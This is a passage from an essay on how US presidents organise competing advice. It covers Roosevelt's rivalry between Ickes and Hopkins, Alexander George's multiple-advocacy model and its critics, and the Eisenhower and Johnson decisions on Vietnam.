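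Roosevelt divided the work three ways. Frank Walker, a lawyer and party fundraiser, ran the office that received applications. Ickes chaired the committee that recommended which ones to fund. Hopkins headed what became the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which checked on progress and made sure that people on relief got the jobs. Ickes's committee had so many members, including bankers, mayors, farmers and trade unionists, that Vanity Fair called it more of a mass meeting than a committee. Its recommendations also needed Roosevelt's approval, as he reminded officials in a letter, published by the American Presidency Project, that set deadlines of 12 September 1935 for applications and 17 September for the committee's final action.

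Hopkins's instructions also gave him a minor power to run small projects of his own, and he made these the largest part of the programme. Projects costing more than $25,000 were supposed to go to Ickes, but Hopkins's staff could split a large project into several small ones. A mayor who wanted a sewer had good reason to help them, because the PWA would usually give the city 45 per cent of the cost and expect it to find or borrow the rest, while the WPA paid nearly all the wages.

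Hopkins and Ickes each emphasised results that the other left out. Hopkins counted the people he took off relief, and once told congressmen that $1.5 billion would employ an average of two million. Ickes pointed to the dams and bridges that would still be standing decades later, and to the jobs his orders created in steel mills and cement works. If Roosevelt had heard only from Hopkins, he might have considered a programme with few workers on site a failure, while Ickes alone might have led him to accept slowness as necessary for good construction.

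In September Roosevelt called Ickes and Hopkins to his home at Hyde Park, New York, where he decided mostly in Hopkins's favour. By then the newspaper columnists Pearson and Allen (1935) were writing in *Merry-Go-Round* of a "death battle" between the two. The quarrel had spread to outside allies. In a letter of 14 October, later offered for sale by Swann Galleries, Roosevelt assured a lawyer for the American Federation of Labor that Hopkins was not favouring WPA applications over PWA ones. He wrote it aboard the cruiser *Houston*, on a holiday voyage to which he had invited Ickes and Hopkins. The ship's newspaper carried a mock announcement that their feud had been buried at sea.

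The feud continued after the voyage, and the harm it did is hard to measure. Two organisations examined the same proposals, cities waited for answers, and Ickes repeatedly threatened to resign. The president spent hours on disputes that a clearer order might have prevented. The arrangement also gave him two programmes that did different things well, and a running comparison between them. But he could probably have had most of that with a firm boundary between the agencies. The vague boundary mainly gave him early notice of disputes, including some it had caused.

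### Design or temperament

Critics object that Schlesinger took what most people at the time considered bad administration and presented it as a technique. He was inclined to think well of conflict. The Nation's *The Power Historian* describes his major early works as an attempt to prove that American liberalism had triumphed through conflict. First Things' *Our New Deal Nation* discusses the views of the historian Alonzo Hamby, who calls the tradition of writing about Roosevelt that Schlesinger helped to found "near-adulatory". Roosevelt also won four presidential elections, and it is easy to assume that any habit of such a successful president contributed to his success.

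Roosevelt may have encouraged rivalry among his officials because he enjoyed it, rather than as a deliberate plan. Schlesinger himself, in an interview with American Heritage, spoke of Roosevelt's "relish for confused, competitive administrative situations". Government Executive argues that presidents generally drift into improvised management because it suits them, without weighing its advantages. Roosevelt also hated dismissing people, and it was easier to give a disappointing official a rival than to fire him.

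Dickinson (1997) argues in *Bitter Harvest* that Roosevelt consciously avoided a large White House staff of specialists, and that competition made the staff he had easier to manage. An aide who expects a rival to expose his mistakes needs less supervision. *Bitter Harvest* traces these practices into Roosevelt's management of the Second World War, so they were more than a response to the first emergency.

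The strongest evidence against a grand design is that Roosevelt tried to remove many of the overlaps. In 1937 he backed a plan to combine about a hundred agencies into a few large departments. Congress eventually passed a much weaker law that, according to The Politics Teacher's *The Executive Office of the President*, denied him the power to consolidate agencies on that scale. He would have had little reason to propose the plan if he had created the overlaps mainly to keep himself informed. Many of them probably arose because starting an agency was quicker than reforming a department. The 1935 arrangement was also politically useful, since Roosevelt had promised during the struggle over the bill to direct the spending himself.

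Roosevelt probably created the competition between his aides deliberately. He can't have asked two people the same thing by accident, and he had to prepare in order to know more than the person reporting to him. But much of the competition between agencies was already happening when he made use of it, as Charles V had used the quarrel between his ministers.

### What it demanded of the president

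Competitive staffing creates more work for the president. When a subordinate settles a dispute, the president doesn't need to hear about it, but Roosevelt had to understand the dispute, remember what each side had told him before, and decide. Good Authority's *Where's that Team of Rivals?* (2013) notes that when competition takes place higher in the hierarchy, coordination becomes harder and more of the burden falls on the president. Collecting and comparing reports also leaves him less time to think about the decision.

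The president also has to enjoy conflict, or at least not mind it. His aides may dislike it. Roosevelt used charm and humour to keep people working for him after he had humiliated them or cut their authority. Bert Rockman, a scholar of the presidency whom Schaefer quotes, thought Neustadt's ideal president would have to be "extraordinarily (perhaps impossibly) wise".

Competition also does not make separate policies fit together. American Heritage's *Why Candidates Still Use FDR as Their Measure* cites the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett's complaint that the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of reform and recovery, never had a consistent philosophy. Rexford Tugwell, Roosevelt's former undersecretary of agriculture, accused him of "planting protective shrubbery on the slopes of a volcano". Ickes and Hopkins could each show Roosevelt what was wrong with the other's programme, but neither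 was responsible for working out how much the whole government should spend in a depression.

Roosevelt did not always seek competing advice, and sometimes he ignored it. In 1937 he tried to add up to six judges to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his laws. He prepared the plan in secret with his attorney general and told the rest of the cabinet on the day he announced it, so nobody could argue against it in time. The plan failed in Congress. In 1942 he made the terrible decision to authorise the army to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. His attorney general opposed the removal, and a private investigator working for him had reported months earlier that Japanese Americans were overwhelmingly loyal.

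By Roosevelt's second term, there was more work than one man could keep track of in his head. Until then, the law had provided for only a small personal staff, and many presidential advisers officially held jobs in other agencies (Rowling, *Franklin Roosevelt's advisory system*, 1974). In 1937, a committee under Louis Brownlow, an expert on public administration, told Roosevelt that "the President needs help". It proposed a few assistants who would "issue no orders, make no decisions, emit no public statements" (quoted in Stone, *Hail to the Chiefs*). They would help the president without standing between him and his department heads.

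Congress agreed to the assistants in 1939, and Roosevelt created the Executive Office of the President that September. The Office included six presidential assistants and the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending requests from the whole government. The Bureau gave him a permanent staff to compare what the agencies told him. A budget examiner with no programme of his own could now find fault with Hopkins, so Roosevelt no longer had to wait for Ickes to do it. Neustadt says the change turned a private office into a "President's Department".

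Roosevelt gave up only part of the old method. Dickinson sees nonpartisan agencies and competition as complementary, since the agencies supplied information and competition kept the staff under control. But the new office created a risk that the old arrangement had largely avoided. Brookings' *Organizing the Presidency* (2002) reports that during Roosevelt's third term, some advisers built up independent power in the White House and often took over decisions that belonged to department heads. Hopkins, by then Roosevelt's closest adviser on the war, was living in the White House.

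### Three ways to run a White House

In *Managing the White House* (1974), Richard Tanner Johnson compared Roosevelt's methods with those of his successors and distinguished three styles of management. They differ mainly in what happens when advisers disagree.

| Style | How advice reaches the president | Main benefit | Main cost | Johnson's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Through a fixed hierarchy in which each official covers a subject | Orderly analysis that saves the president time | Officials may filter out disagreement on the way up | Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon |
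| Competitive | From rivals with overlapping tasks, whose disputes the president settles | More information and more options | Heavy demands on the president, and infighting | Roosevelt |
| Collegial | From a team that works through the problem with the president | Advisers can combine their ideas | Heavy demands on the president, and a risk that the team talks itself into agreement | Kennedy |

The competitive and collegial styles both give a president several advisers. Roosevelt's aides often did not know what the others had told him, whereas members of a collegial team hear each other's views before they reach a conclusion. Team members can therefore correct each other's mistakes, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may have influenced each other. Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy as a managed alternative to the competitive, collegial and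 formalistic styles. He wanted advisers to argue openly without the president having to organise the debate.

Johnson's categories are simplifications, and Roosevelt moved towards formal staffing in 1939 without abandoning competition. Few presidents have imitated him. The White House staff has grown from about forty people in his time to around 450. Cohen and Walcott (2020) argue in *Office of the Chief of Staff* that a president can no longer run it without a chief of staff to coordinate the work.

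### The comparison with Donald Trump

Donald Trump's first White House, which began in 2017, revived interest in the competitive style. Brookings' *Inexperience in the White House breeds friction across the executive branch* reports that Trump preferred hearing competing voices to running a top-down White House. *President Trump as Manager* (Lewis, Bernhard and You, 2018) likens his preferences to Roosevelt's. Trump gave aides similar assignments, left reporting lines unclear, and let many people walk into his office. His first chief of staff, Reince Priebus, recalled that Trump would put his commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, and his economic adviser, Gary Cohn, in front of him and tell them to fight it out over tariffs.

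Lewis and colleagues doubt that Trump could benefit from the arrangement as Roosevelt did. Roosevelt had been a state senator, assistant secretary of the navy and governor of New York, so he knew where to look for information and could often tell when an official was bluffing. Trump had never worked in government. Roosevelt also had a full set of appointees to compete with one another, whereas many of Trump's senior posts were still empty after a year. About a third of the White House staff left that year, three times the rate under Barack Obama, and took what they had learned with them.

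Da Vinha (2019), in *Competition, Conflict, and Conformity*, points to Trump's detachment from policy and his habit of improvising. A president who does not follow the details cannot easily check what rival advisers tell him, so the winner may simply be the one he likes better or the last to speak to him. For example, before Trump's speech to NATO leaders in May 2017, officials approved a draft that reaffirmed the members' promise to defend one another. According to Government Executive, several advisers reportedly persuaded Trump to cut that passage at the last moment.

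On other occasions there was no competition. Pfiffner (2018), in *Organizing the Trump Presidency*, describes how two aides, Stephen Miller and Steve Bannon, secretly prepared the January 2017 order barring travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. They bypassed the usual departmental review, and the acting attorney general first read the order after it appeared online. Pfiffner also thinks few staff members would risk opposing the president's daughter or son-in-law, both of whom had White House offices.

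These early judgments rely heavily on press reports and on leaks from people who were fighting one another, so they may exaggerate the disorder. Pfiffner himself describes one decision that fits the Roosevelt comparison much better. Before Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017, Cohn, Trump's daughter Ivanka and the secretaries of state and defence argued for staying or stressed the danger of climate change, while Bannon and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency argued for leaving. The debate lasted months, and Trump appears to have listened to both sides before choosing to leave.

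## Alexander George's design for multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, Alexander George (1972), a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed a system in which officials who favour different policies argue in front of the president, who then decides. He did not want presidents to depend on luck to hear both sides, as Trump did over the Paris agreement, when people close to him happened to disagree. Diplomats, generals and budget officials will disagree anyway, because they have different jobs and see different information, and George wanted presidents to use those disagreements instead of suppressing them. Unlike Roosevelt's competing aides, the advocates in George's system hear and answer one another, and a member of the president's staff organises the debate.

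### The executive's three tasks

George says the executive must make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering, even out the resources the advocates need, and find and correct "malfunctions", his term for faults in the process, before they affect the decision. He assigns the daily work to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now usually called the national security adviser, and describes the job as that of a custodian.

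Suppose a friendly government is losing a civil war and asks the president for troops. The secretary of defence wants to send them, while the secretary of state would rather send money and weapons. They argue fiercely, but both assume that the United States must save the government. A diplomat who has served in the country thinks its government will fall whatever the United States does, and would start talking to the rebels. Nobody at the president's meeting holds that view, so the custodian has to bring in the diplomat or find someone outside the US government to argue for negotiation.

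Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, summarises George's view that disagreement alone does not guarantee that a president will hear the alternatives properly. The advocates also need similar intellectual and bureaucratic resources. Suppose the secretary of defence arrives with fresh intelligence and a plan that a large staff has spent weeks costing, while the diplomat has some old cables and a strong conviction. The president may find the secretary more persuasive only because the secretary had more help.

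Other advantages are harder to see. The secretary meets the president every week and has his trust, so a hint from her may count for more than a long paper from the diplomat. Her department would have to carry out the decision, which gives her opinion extra weight. George also counts allies in Congress, in the press and among experts as a resource, because officials who have them can keep arguing their case outside the government. Skill in bargaining and persuasion matters too. He wanted the same balance in the working groups that prepare questions for the president, since a department gains little from a seat if it sends someone without the competence or standing to argue.

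The custodian can lend the diplomat some analysts, make sure both sides see the same intelligence, and reserve time for the weaker side at the meeting. But he can't give the diplomat the influence that comes from ten years of friendship with the president. At best he might persuade a more senior official to support the case for negotiation.

Evenly matched advocates may still know too little. In 1954 President Eisenhower decided against intervening to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. George considered the debate before the decision unusually vigorous and effective, but he thought none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their arguments. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, opposed intervention and had ordered a detailed study, but he seems to have submitted it only after Eisenhower had decided.

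### The custodian

In *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, Burke (2024) lists the custodian's duties as George set them out in a 1980 book. The custodian balances resources, strengthens weak advocates, and brings in new advisers to argue for unpopular options. He opens new channels of information so that nobody has to rely on one. When necessary, he asks people with no stake in a proposal to check its assumptions. He also watches the process for malfunctions and corrects them.

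George thought the custodian should not take on four other jobs that presidents often give to the same person:

- *Policy adviser.* A custodian who favours sending troops has a reason to give the diplomat a bad slot on the agenda. Even if he is scrupulously fair, his colleagues may not believe it. As Pfiffner points out, officials who doubt that their views are reaching the president accurately will find their own private routes to him.
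- *Public spokesman.* After defending a policy on television, the custodian would embarrass himself by bringing the president evidence that it was failing.
- *Guardian of the president's personal power.* He might keep out a sound option because it would cost the president votes or influence.
- *Operator.* A custodian who carries out policy has to judge his own work.

The Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s showed the danger of the operator's job. Staff of the National Security Council, the body that coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, helped to run secret arms sales to Iran. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, found that the staff had taken direct control of the operation, that senior officials had reviewed it too rarely, and that nobody had regularly evaluated its progress. The staff were best placed to demand such evaluations, but they were running the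 operation.

George's closest model was Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who organised the council's work for Eisenhower. George quotes a former member of the council's staff who recalled that Eisenhower's special assistants, apart from the last, were not experts in foreign affairs or defence. They ran the system for the president and did not give independent advice. McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Kennedy and Johnson, is a less clear case. One writer thought Bundy understood the conflict between his duties and tried to put the president's freedom of choice first. A much harsher critic reported that Bundy sometimes acted as an advocate instead of an arbiter, and that he favoured sending American troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965. If so, he was responsible for keeping open the president's alternatives to a policy he himself wanted.

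Few of Bundy's successors have accepted George's restrictions. Burke finds that every national security adviser since Eisenhower's time has advocated some policies. Brent Scowcroft, who served Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush, told Burke that colleagues expect the adviser to have opinions, and accept them once they trust him to present their own views honestly. Daalder and Destler (2019) likewise say that an adviser must push the process towards a decision while representing other agencies' views faithfully. Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, uses the Carter years to argue that a custodian can improve a debate by joining it when the other advisers all agree. This is a reasonable exception, but the custodian decides when it applies.

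### Nine malfunctions

George looked for malfunctions in decisions about whether the United States should commit itself abroad, intervene or escalate. Several of these cases went wrong in more than one way, above all the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. He identified nine malfunctions:

1. The president and his advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and what to do about it. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American officials defined the situation in a way that left resistance as almost the only response.
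2. The advisers disagree, but their debate leaves out serious possibilities. Officials can arrange this by surrounding their favourite option with "straw men" that nobody would choose. James Thomson, a former official, wrote that Johnson's advisers on Vietnam converged on bombing the North although he had asked for all the options. Other accounts suggest that Johnson had made it clear he did not intend to lose the South.
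3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option. Officials can have good reason to keep quiet. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly tried to stop the bombing in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner discussions for months.
4. The advisers settle their differences without the president's knowledge and bring him a unanimous recommendation.
5. The advisers agree among themselves that the president must face a difficult decision, but nobody tells him. Neustadt saw this in November 1950, as General Douglas MacArthur's forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border.
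6. The president depends on a single channel of information, as Kennedy did before the Bay of Pigs.
7. Only the supporters of a plan have tested its main assumptions. The CIA both promoted the Bay of Pigs plan and supplied the main judgments about whether it would work.
8. The president asks for opinions on a course he prefers, hears an objection, and does not ask qualified people to examine it. George Ball, a senior State Department official, later recalled warning Kennedy in 1961 that sending troops to Vietnam could eventually mean sending 300,000. Kennedy dismissed the idea.
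9. A consensus impresses the president, and he does not find out how firm it is, how his advisers reached it, or whether it is justified. Schlesinger, the historian of the New Deal, was a White House aide in 1961 and opposed the Bay of Pigs plan in private memos, but he said little at the meetings.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a malfunction occurred. In Neustadt's account of November 1950, Truman's advisers feared that China would enter the war in force, but none of them asked him to change MacArthur's orders. David McLellan, another political scientist, later showed that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was fairly optimistic at two meetings on 21 November. Washington's anxiety had peaked around 9 November. George argues that it eased because the Chinese forces then broke off contact, and each quiet day made MacArthur's plan look safer. China launched its all-out offensive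 a few days after the meetings. If George is right, the advisers failed to speak up early in the month, but by 21 November they had less to warn Truman about because they had persuaded themselves that the danger had receded.

George warned against judging a decision only by its outcome, which also depends on later events. Many people who think the United States was right to defend South Korea could still agree that its leaders considered too few alternatives. He also admitted that his evidence came from a special class of foreign policy decisions and that he would have liked a broader range.

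### A single channel of information

A president who depends on one source of information can hold an excellent debate and still make a bad decision, because every advocate argues from the same report. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy's advisers could question the CIA's estimates of the exiles' chances, but they had little separate information to correct them with. Afterwards, the White House set up a situation room that received cables directly from several departments, so the president's own staff could compare them.

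George notes that the situation room had a side effect, which was to make it easier for the National Security Council's staff to involve themselves in the departments' internal business. Burke reports that on many occasions the staff initiated diplomatic cables as well as clearing them. A custodian who collects his own information can better check what the departments tell the president, but he can also easily start telling them what to do.

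A second source of information is also less useful once the president has made the main decision. When a revolt broke out in the Dominican Republic in April 1965, Johnson relied heavily on his embassy there. On 29 April he sent John Bartlow Martin, a former ambassador to the country, as a second source. By then Johnson had decided to intervene openly, and American forces were carrying out the decision. Martin could still help him manage the intervention, but was too late to help him decide whether to begin it.

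George drew on work by the political scientist Martin Landau, who had argued that overlap between agencies is not always wasteful. Engineers can make a machine more reliable than any of its parts by including spares, and a president can similarly get more reliable information by using several sources. But if three departments base their reports on the same embassy cable, the president still has only one source.

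### Agreement out of the president's sight

In the example of the president whose ally wants troops, the two secretaries could make a deal over lunch before the meeting. The secretary of state agrees to support a small force, and the secretary of defence agrees to pay for more economic aid. Their joint paper recommends both. The president doesn't learn that the secretary of state expects the troops to fail, or that the secretary of defence considers the force too small. He gets a policy that neither secretary would have chosen alone, and their unanimity makes it look safer than either original proposal.

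Officials have respectable reasons to compromise before they report to the president. They want to save the president's time, and each avoids the risk of losing outright. But a president who sees only the final paper can't tell whether the departments agreed or struck a deal, so the custodian has to find out what they thought before they compromised.

The problem has persisted beyond the officials George studied. *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) argues that agency review often eliminates options that challenge conventional wisdom or would require a department to give something up. Reform ideas from Barack Obama's National Security Council included a rule that distinct alternatives reach the president even without every agency's support.

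According to Defense One (2022), Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told an audience that Biden would question the premise of a consensus recommendation that had passed several layers of review. Sullivan offered this as a sign that the process worked, but it also means that many clever people had reviewed the proposal without noticing or challenging its premise. George would probably not have wanted to rely on Biden for this. He observed that experts often tacitly agree not to challenge one another's expertise, and that someone from another field can disrupt this agreement by asking naive questions, but he doubted that the chief decision-maker could play this part adequately.

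A custodian who breaks up a consensus may also attract suspicion. In the early 1960s, some American officials promoted the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. In one account of how Johnson came to back away from the plan, Bundy stepped in as a neutral guardian of the president's options. In others, he was a hidden opponent who had been waiting for his chance. Bundy would have given Johnson much the same warning in either role.

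### Why bargaining and devil's advocates fall short

Government departments already compete, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom had made a strong case for letting them bargain. In what he called partisan mutual adjustment, each group pursues its own aims and adapts to what the others do, and the result can take account of many interests without anyone overseeing the whole. George accepted that bargaining is unavoidable but worried that the strongest departments are not necessarily the best informed.

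One of George's examples concerns biological weapons. Only the army really wanted to keep them, and within the army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But the departments found it easier to avoid a fight, and neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. The question reached the president only after Nixon's White House began ordering formal studies of policy questions, and Nixon then renounced the weapons.

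In George's scheme, the custodian controls the process and the advocates supply competing arguments. A small analytical staff that answers to the president can check the advocates' claims and show them what they would give up in a proposed compromise. The president then decides, which may also help to prevent deadlock. In 1965 the economist Joseph Bower published a study of 58 simulated budget committees, each of three Harvard business students. He recognised that severe conflict could stop a group from agreeing. George pointed out that these committees had no leader and had to decide unanimously or by majority. A leader who listened to the argument and then decided might keep the benefits of conflict without the paralysis, though Bower had not tested this.

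A much simpler alternative is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own beliefs. The psychologist Irving Janis suggested this as a remedy for groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group under pressure to stop questioning its own assumptions. George was more doubtful, and cited Thomson's account of how the Johnson administration "domesticated" its dissenters on Vietnam. Ball sincerely opposed escalation, but his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. They could listen to him politely, feel they had given the other side a fair hearing, and carry on.

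An advocate in George's sense wants to win. She has an alternative to propose and, if the custodian has done his job, the staff to work it out in detail. A devil's advocate has less reason to persist, and the other participants know this. He may still uncover a bad assumption, so he is useful when no sincere opponent is available. George did not dismiss devil's advocates altogether, but he did not think they could replace real ones.

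### Destler's objections

I. M. Destler, a foreign policy scholar at the Brookings Institution, argued in a reply to George, published in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, that multiple advocacy had limits and costs that George had neglected (*Comment*, 1972).

Destler's most damaging objection concerns the custodian's power. George defines the job carefully, but says much less about how its holder would make a secretary of defence cooperate. Destler saw the same flaw in cruder plans to create a new super-official for foreign policy. Cutler's example did not reassure him, because Cutler seems to have had far less influence than the custodian would need.

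George proposes giving the special assistant clear responsibility for the process, as its custodian, and relieving him of the conflicting jobs. This would give him a mandate, but the secretary of defence could still ignore him unless she believed the president would take his side. Officials usually win such backing by giving the president good advice, which George forbids the custodian to do. A president could get around this by sending back every proposal that had bypassed the custodian, but he would have to do so even when he liked the proposal.

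Destler also thought the scheme paid too little attention to what happens after a decision. The president may decide to send weapons but no troops, and the army may then send so many "trainers" that they amount to a small force. Destler quoted Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who called it nonsense to believe that officials consistently follow presidential orders. Kissinger said he had to spend considerable time making sure they did.

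George limited his study to the quality of decisions, but he acknowledged that a decision's effectiveness depends partly on whether subordinates accept it, and that the best choice may not be the one they would most willingly carry out. When a strategic decision is hard to reverse, he would give priority to making it well. Debate can also reveal practical difficulties early, because the people who will carry out the decision take part. Someone still has to check what they do afterwards, but George did not want the custodian to become an operator. The Tower Commission later suggested a middle course, in which the national security adviser monitors how departments carry out a decision but does not run the operation.

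Destler borrowed a further point from Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides. A president who chooses between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. He will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member who has staked her prestige on an option, because he needs her to remain effective. Open debate can make this worse, since she has now committed herself in front of her colleagues. The custodian can give a diplomat more analysts, but can't make the president as reluctant to disappoint the diplomat as to humiliate a secretary of defence. George's scheme has no complete answer, though a fair hearing may make defeat easier to accept. Private bargaining doesn't remove the problem either, because the president then avoids humiliating his advisers only by not finding out what they think.

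Destler preferred to build the president's team around the secretary of state and senior State Department officials, who could influence daily operations more easily than a White House aide. That would help with carrying out decisions and give the process a leader with authority. But the secretary would then run debates in which her own department had a stake, and she could become the dominant adviser that multiple advocacy is supposed to prevent.

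### Time, leaks and temperament

George conceded that multiple advocacy takes time, which is especially short in a crisis, when presidents most need a balanced debate. Experiments with simulated crises had found that decision-makers under pressure sought and considered fewer alternatives, although moderate stress could make them more creative. George thought leaders who knew of this danger could improvise safeguards, as Kennedy's team did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the president can't put every question through a full debate, so someone has to decide which ones deserve it.

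Multiple advocacy also makes secrets harder to keep, as Kautilya would have expected, because George's custodian keeps bringing more people into the discussion. An advocate who is losing inside the government has a motive to tell a friendly senator or journalist, and George listed such outside allies among an advocate's resources. If the president responds to a leak by shrinking the group, the advocates of unpopular options are likely to be excluded first.

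The president must also be able to tolerate the arguments. George accepted in his 1980 book that an advisory system has to suit the president's way of handling information and conflict, and that presidents need emotional support, which a roomful of advocates may not provide. Pfiffner quotes Eisenhower's advice to gather people with different viewpoints and "listen to them debate". John McCone, who directed the CIA under Johnson, recorded that Johnson wanted no more divisions of opinion and thought anyone who did not conform to policy should go. No custodian could have run George's system for long under those instructions. Even a president who welcomes disagreement can have too much of it. Kowert argues in *Groupthink or Deadlock* that, depending on a leader's style, too much advice can prevent any decision.

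## What happened when structured disagreement was tried

In 1954 and 1965, forces that the United States supported in Vietnam were close to defeat, and some of the president's advisers wanted to send Americans to fight. Dwight Eisenhower decided against it in 1954, but Lyndon Johnson sent troops in 1965. In *How Presidents Test Reality*, Burke and Greenstein used declassified records and interviews to compare the two decisions, because the two presidents organised their advisers about as differently as any in modern times. According to the journalist Bob Schieffer's summary in *Advice and dissent*, they found that Eisenhower based his decision on good advice and Johnson did not. Burke and Greenstein judged the quality of the advice, not whether either president made the right choice.

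### Eisenhower and Indochina, 1954

By late March 1954 the Vietminh, a Communist-led army, had surrounded the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. On 31 March Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the heads of the armed services whether the United States should offer immediate air support. Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, said no. In *Memorandum by Chief of Staff, United States Army* (1954), he argued that American planes could do little good compared with the danger they would create, because the outcome of the battle would not decide the war and intervention would greatly increase the risk of a general war. Radford asked twice more in the next few days and got the same answer.

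Ridgway addressed this memorandum to Radford and the other chiefs, not to the president. He also believed the chiefs should describe what American forces could do and what would follow, and should recommend a policy only if the president or the secretary of defence asked for one. An officer who believes this will not volunteer an objection, so someone has to make sure he is asked.

Eisenhower had not yet ruled out a strike. His press secretary's entry for the next day, *Hagerty Diary, April 1, 1954*, records that he told two newspaper executives over lunch that he might have to send planes from two aircraft carriers to bomb the besiegers, and would then have to deny it forever. His advisers disagreed even about why they wanted permission from Congress. In a conversation published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested that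 Radford might want to use that permission to strike immediately, before any allies had joined. Radford replied that he had been thinking mainly of Dien Bien Phu.

Twenty-six people attended a meeting of the National Security Council on 6 April. Robert Cutler, whom George later took as his model for the custodian, described the problem and the ways the United States might intervene. He pointed out that the intelligence agencies disagreed about how China would react. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954), the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the three armed services thought China would probably enter the war to save the Vietminh from defeat. CIA director Allen Dulles and the Joint Staff's intelligence officer thought it probably would not. Allen Dulles told the meeting that the split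 was perhaps not as wide as it looked. If Dulles had briefed Eisenhower alone, the president might have heard only that milder version.

Cutler kept returning to questions the others had left open. When the secretary of state proposed forming an alliance to defend Southeast Asia before deciding whether to fight, Cutler asked the military whether forming one would take too long. When Radford and Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, disagreed about giving up the north of Indochina, Cutler asked whether the military really expected to lose the country. He did not argue for or against intervention.

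Early in the discussion, President Eisenhower said with great emphasis that the United States could not possibly intervene alone. He interrupted Stassen twice. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, asked whether the new alliance would commit the country to policing every government in the world, and Eisenhower answered him sharply. Humphrey then repeated his worry, and Stassen was still arguing for more help to the French near the end of the meeting. Both men evidently thought they could annoy the president without being shut out of later discussions.

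The debate also had gaps. Eisenhower said that losing Indochina need not mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia. Later, answering Humphrey, he called Indochina the first in a row of dominoes and said its neighbours would soon fall too. Nobody seems to have pointed out the change, although the case for intervention depended heavily on which statement was true. Ridgway's post entitled him to a seat, but the record attributes no remark to him.

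The council postponed the decision and began military planning in case it was needed. Three days earlier, Dulles and Radford had met eight congressional leaders, and Dulles came away with three conditions. The United States would need allies, France would have to speed up independence for the Indochinese states, and French troops would have to keep fighting. Britain then declined to join. On 29 April the council spent another hour and three-quarters on Indochina, according to a diary note by Vice-President Richard Nixon in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Dien Bien Phu fell on 7 May without an American strike.

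Historians disagree about how much the debate contributed to this. Some think Eisenhower chose to stay out, while others think he wanted to intervene and Congress and the allies stopped him. If the second group is right, the opposition that mattered most came from congressmen and the British government, whom no White House adviser could exclude.

### Johnson and Vietnam, 1965

By July 1965 there were about 75,000 American troops in South Vietnam, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, wanted to send roughly 100,000 more. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wanted to cut America's losses and had been working on alternatives for months. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *George Ball -- Interview II* (1971), he traced one of them, the "Acheson plan", to a meeting with Johnson on 21 April at which someone had proposed an escalation.

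Ball's dissent reached the president. In a memo to Johnson on 1 July, quoted by the diplomatic history archive ADST, Ball began by saying that the South Vietnamese were losing and that nobody could promise victory, however many foreign troops arrived. Johnson met his closest advisers the next day to discuss competing papers by McNamara, Ball and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk. Their recommendations ranged widely, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*.

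On 21 July the advisers met to consider McNamara's plan. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* show that before Johnson came in, they were already discussing how to announce it. One suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a statement of total unanimity.

Johnson arrived at 11.30 and asked what the alternatives were, whether he should tell South Vietnam that the Americans were going home, and whether anyone thought he should reject McNamara's advice. Ball said that he foresaw a dangerous voyage, but promised his support if Johnson decided to go ahead. He said he had already had his "day in court". Johnson told him that Ball had described the danger without offering another course, and asked him to come back with one after lunch.

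That afternoon Ball argued that the United States could not win. He showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public opinion in the Korean War, and warned that the pressure to strike North Vietnam directly would grow as losses rose. He proposed making demands that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that North Vietnam would then end up in control. When Johnson objected that other countries would call the United States a paper tiger, Ball replied that it would be worse for the world's strongest power to fail to defeat guerrillas.

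Nobody in the notes took Ball's side. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said his staff's function was to argue both sides, but he broadly agreed with McNamara's plan and called Ball's a radical switch unsupported by evidence. Rusk feared that the Communist powers would not stop if the United States abandoned a commitment. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

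Johnson questioned the majority, asking what would stop North Vietnam from matching the extra 100,000 men. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the chance of North Vietnam sending more men at fifty-fifty and said larger enemy units would be easier to destroy. Nobody seems to have asked what the United States would do if the war grew on both sides. Johnson also worried about breaking "the word of three presidents", and nobody asked whether all three had given it. Eisenhower, one of the three, denied that he had soon after Johnson repeated the claim in public.

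William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a State Department official, later recalled that Johnson had met McNamara and Rusk privately between the morning and afternoon sessions. No other record of that conversation has turned up. So when Ball made his case, Johnson had probably just heard again from two of the people Ball was trying to refute.

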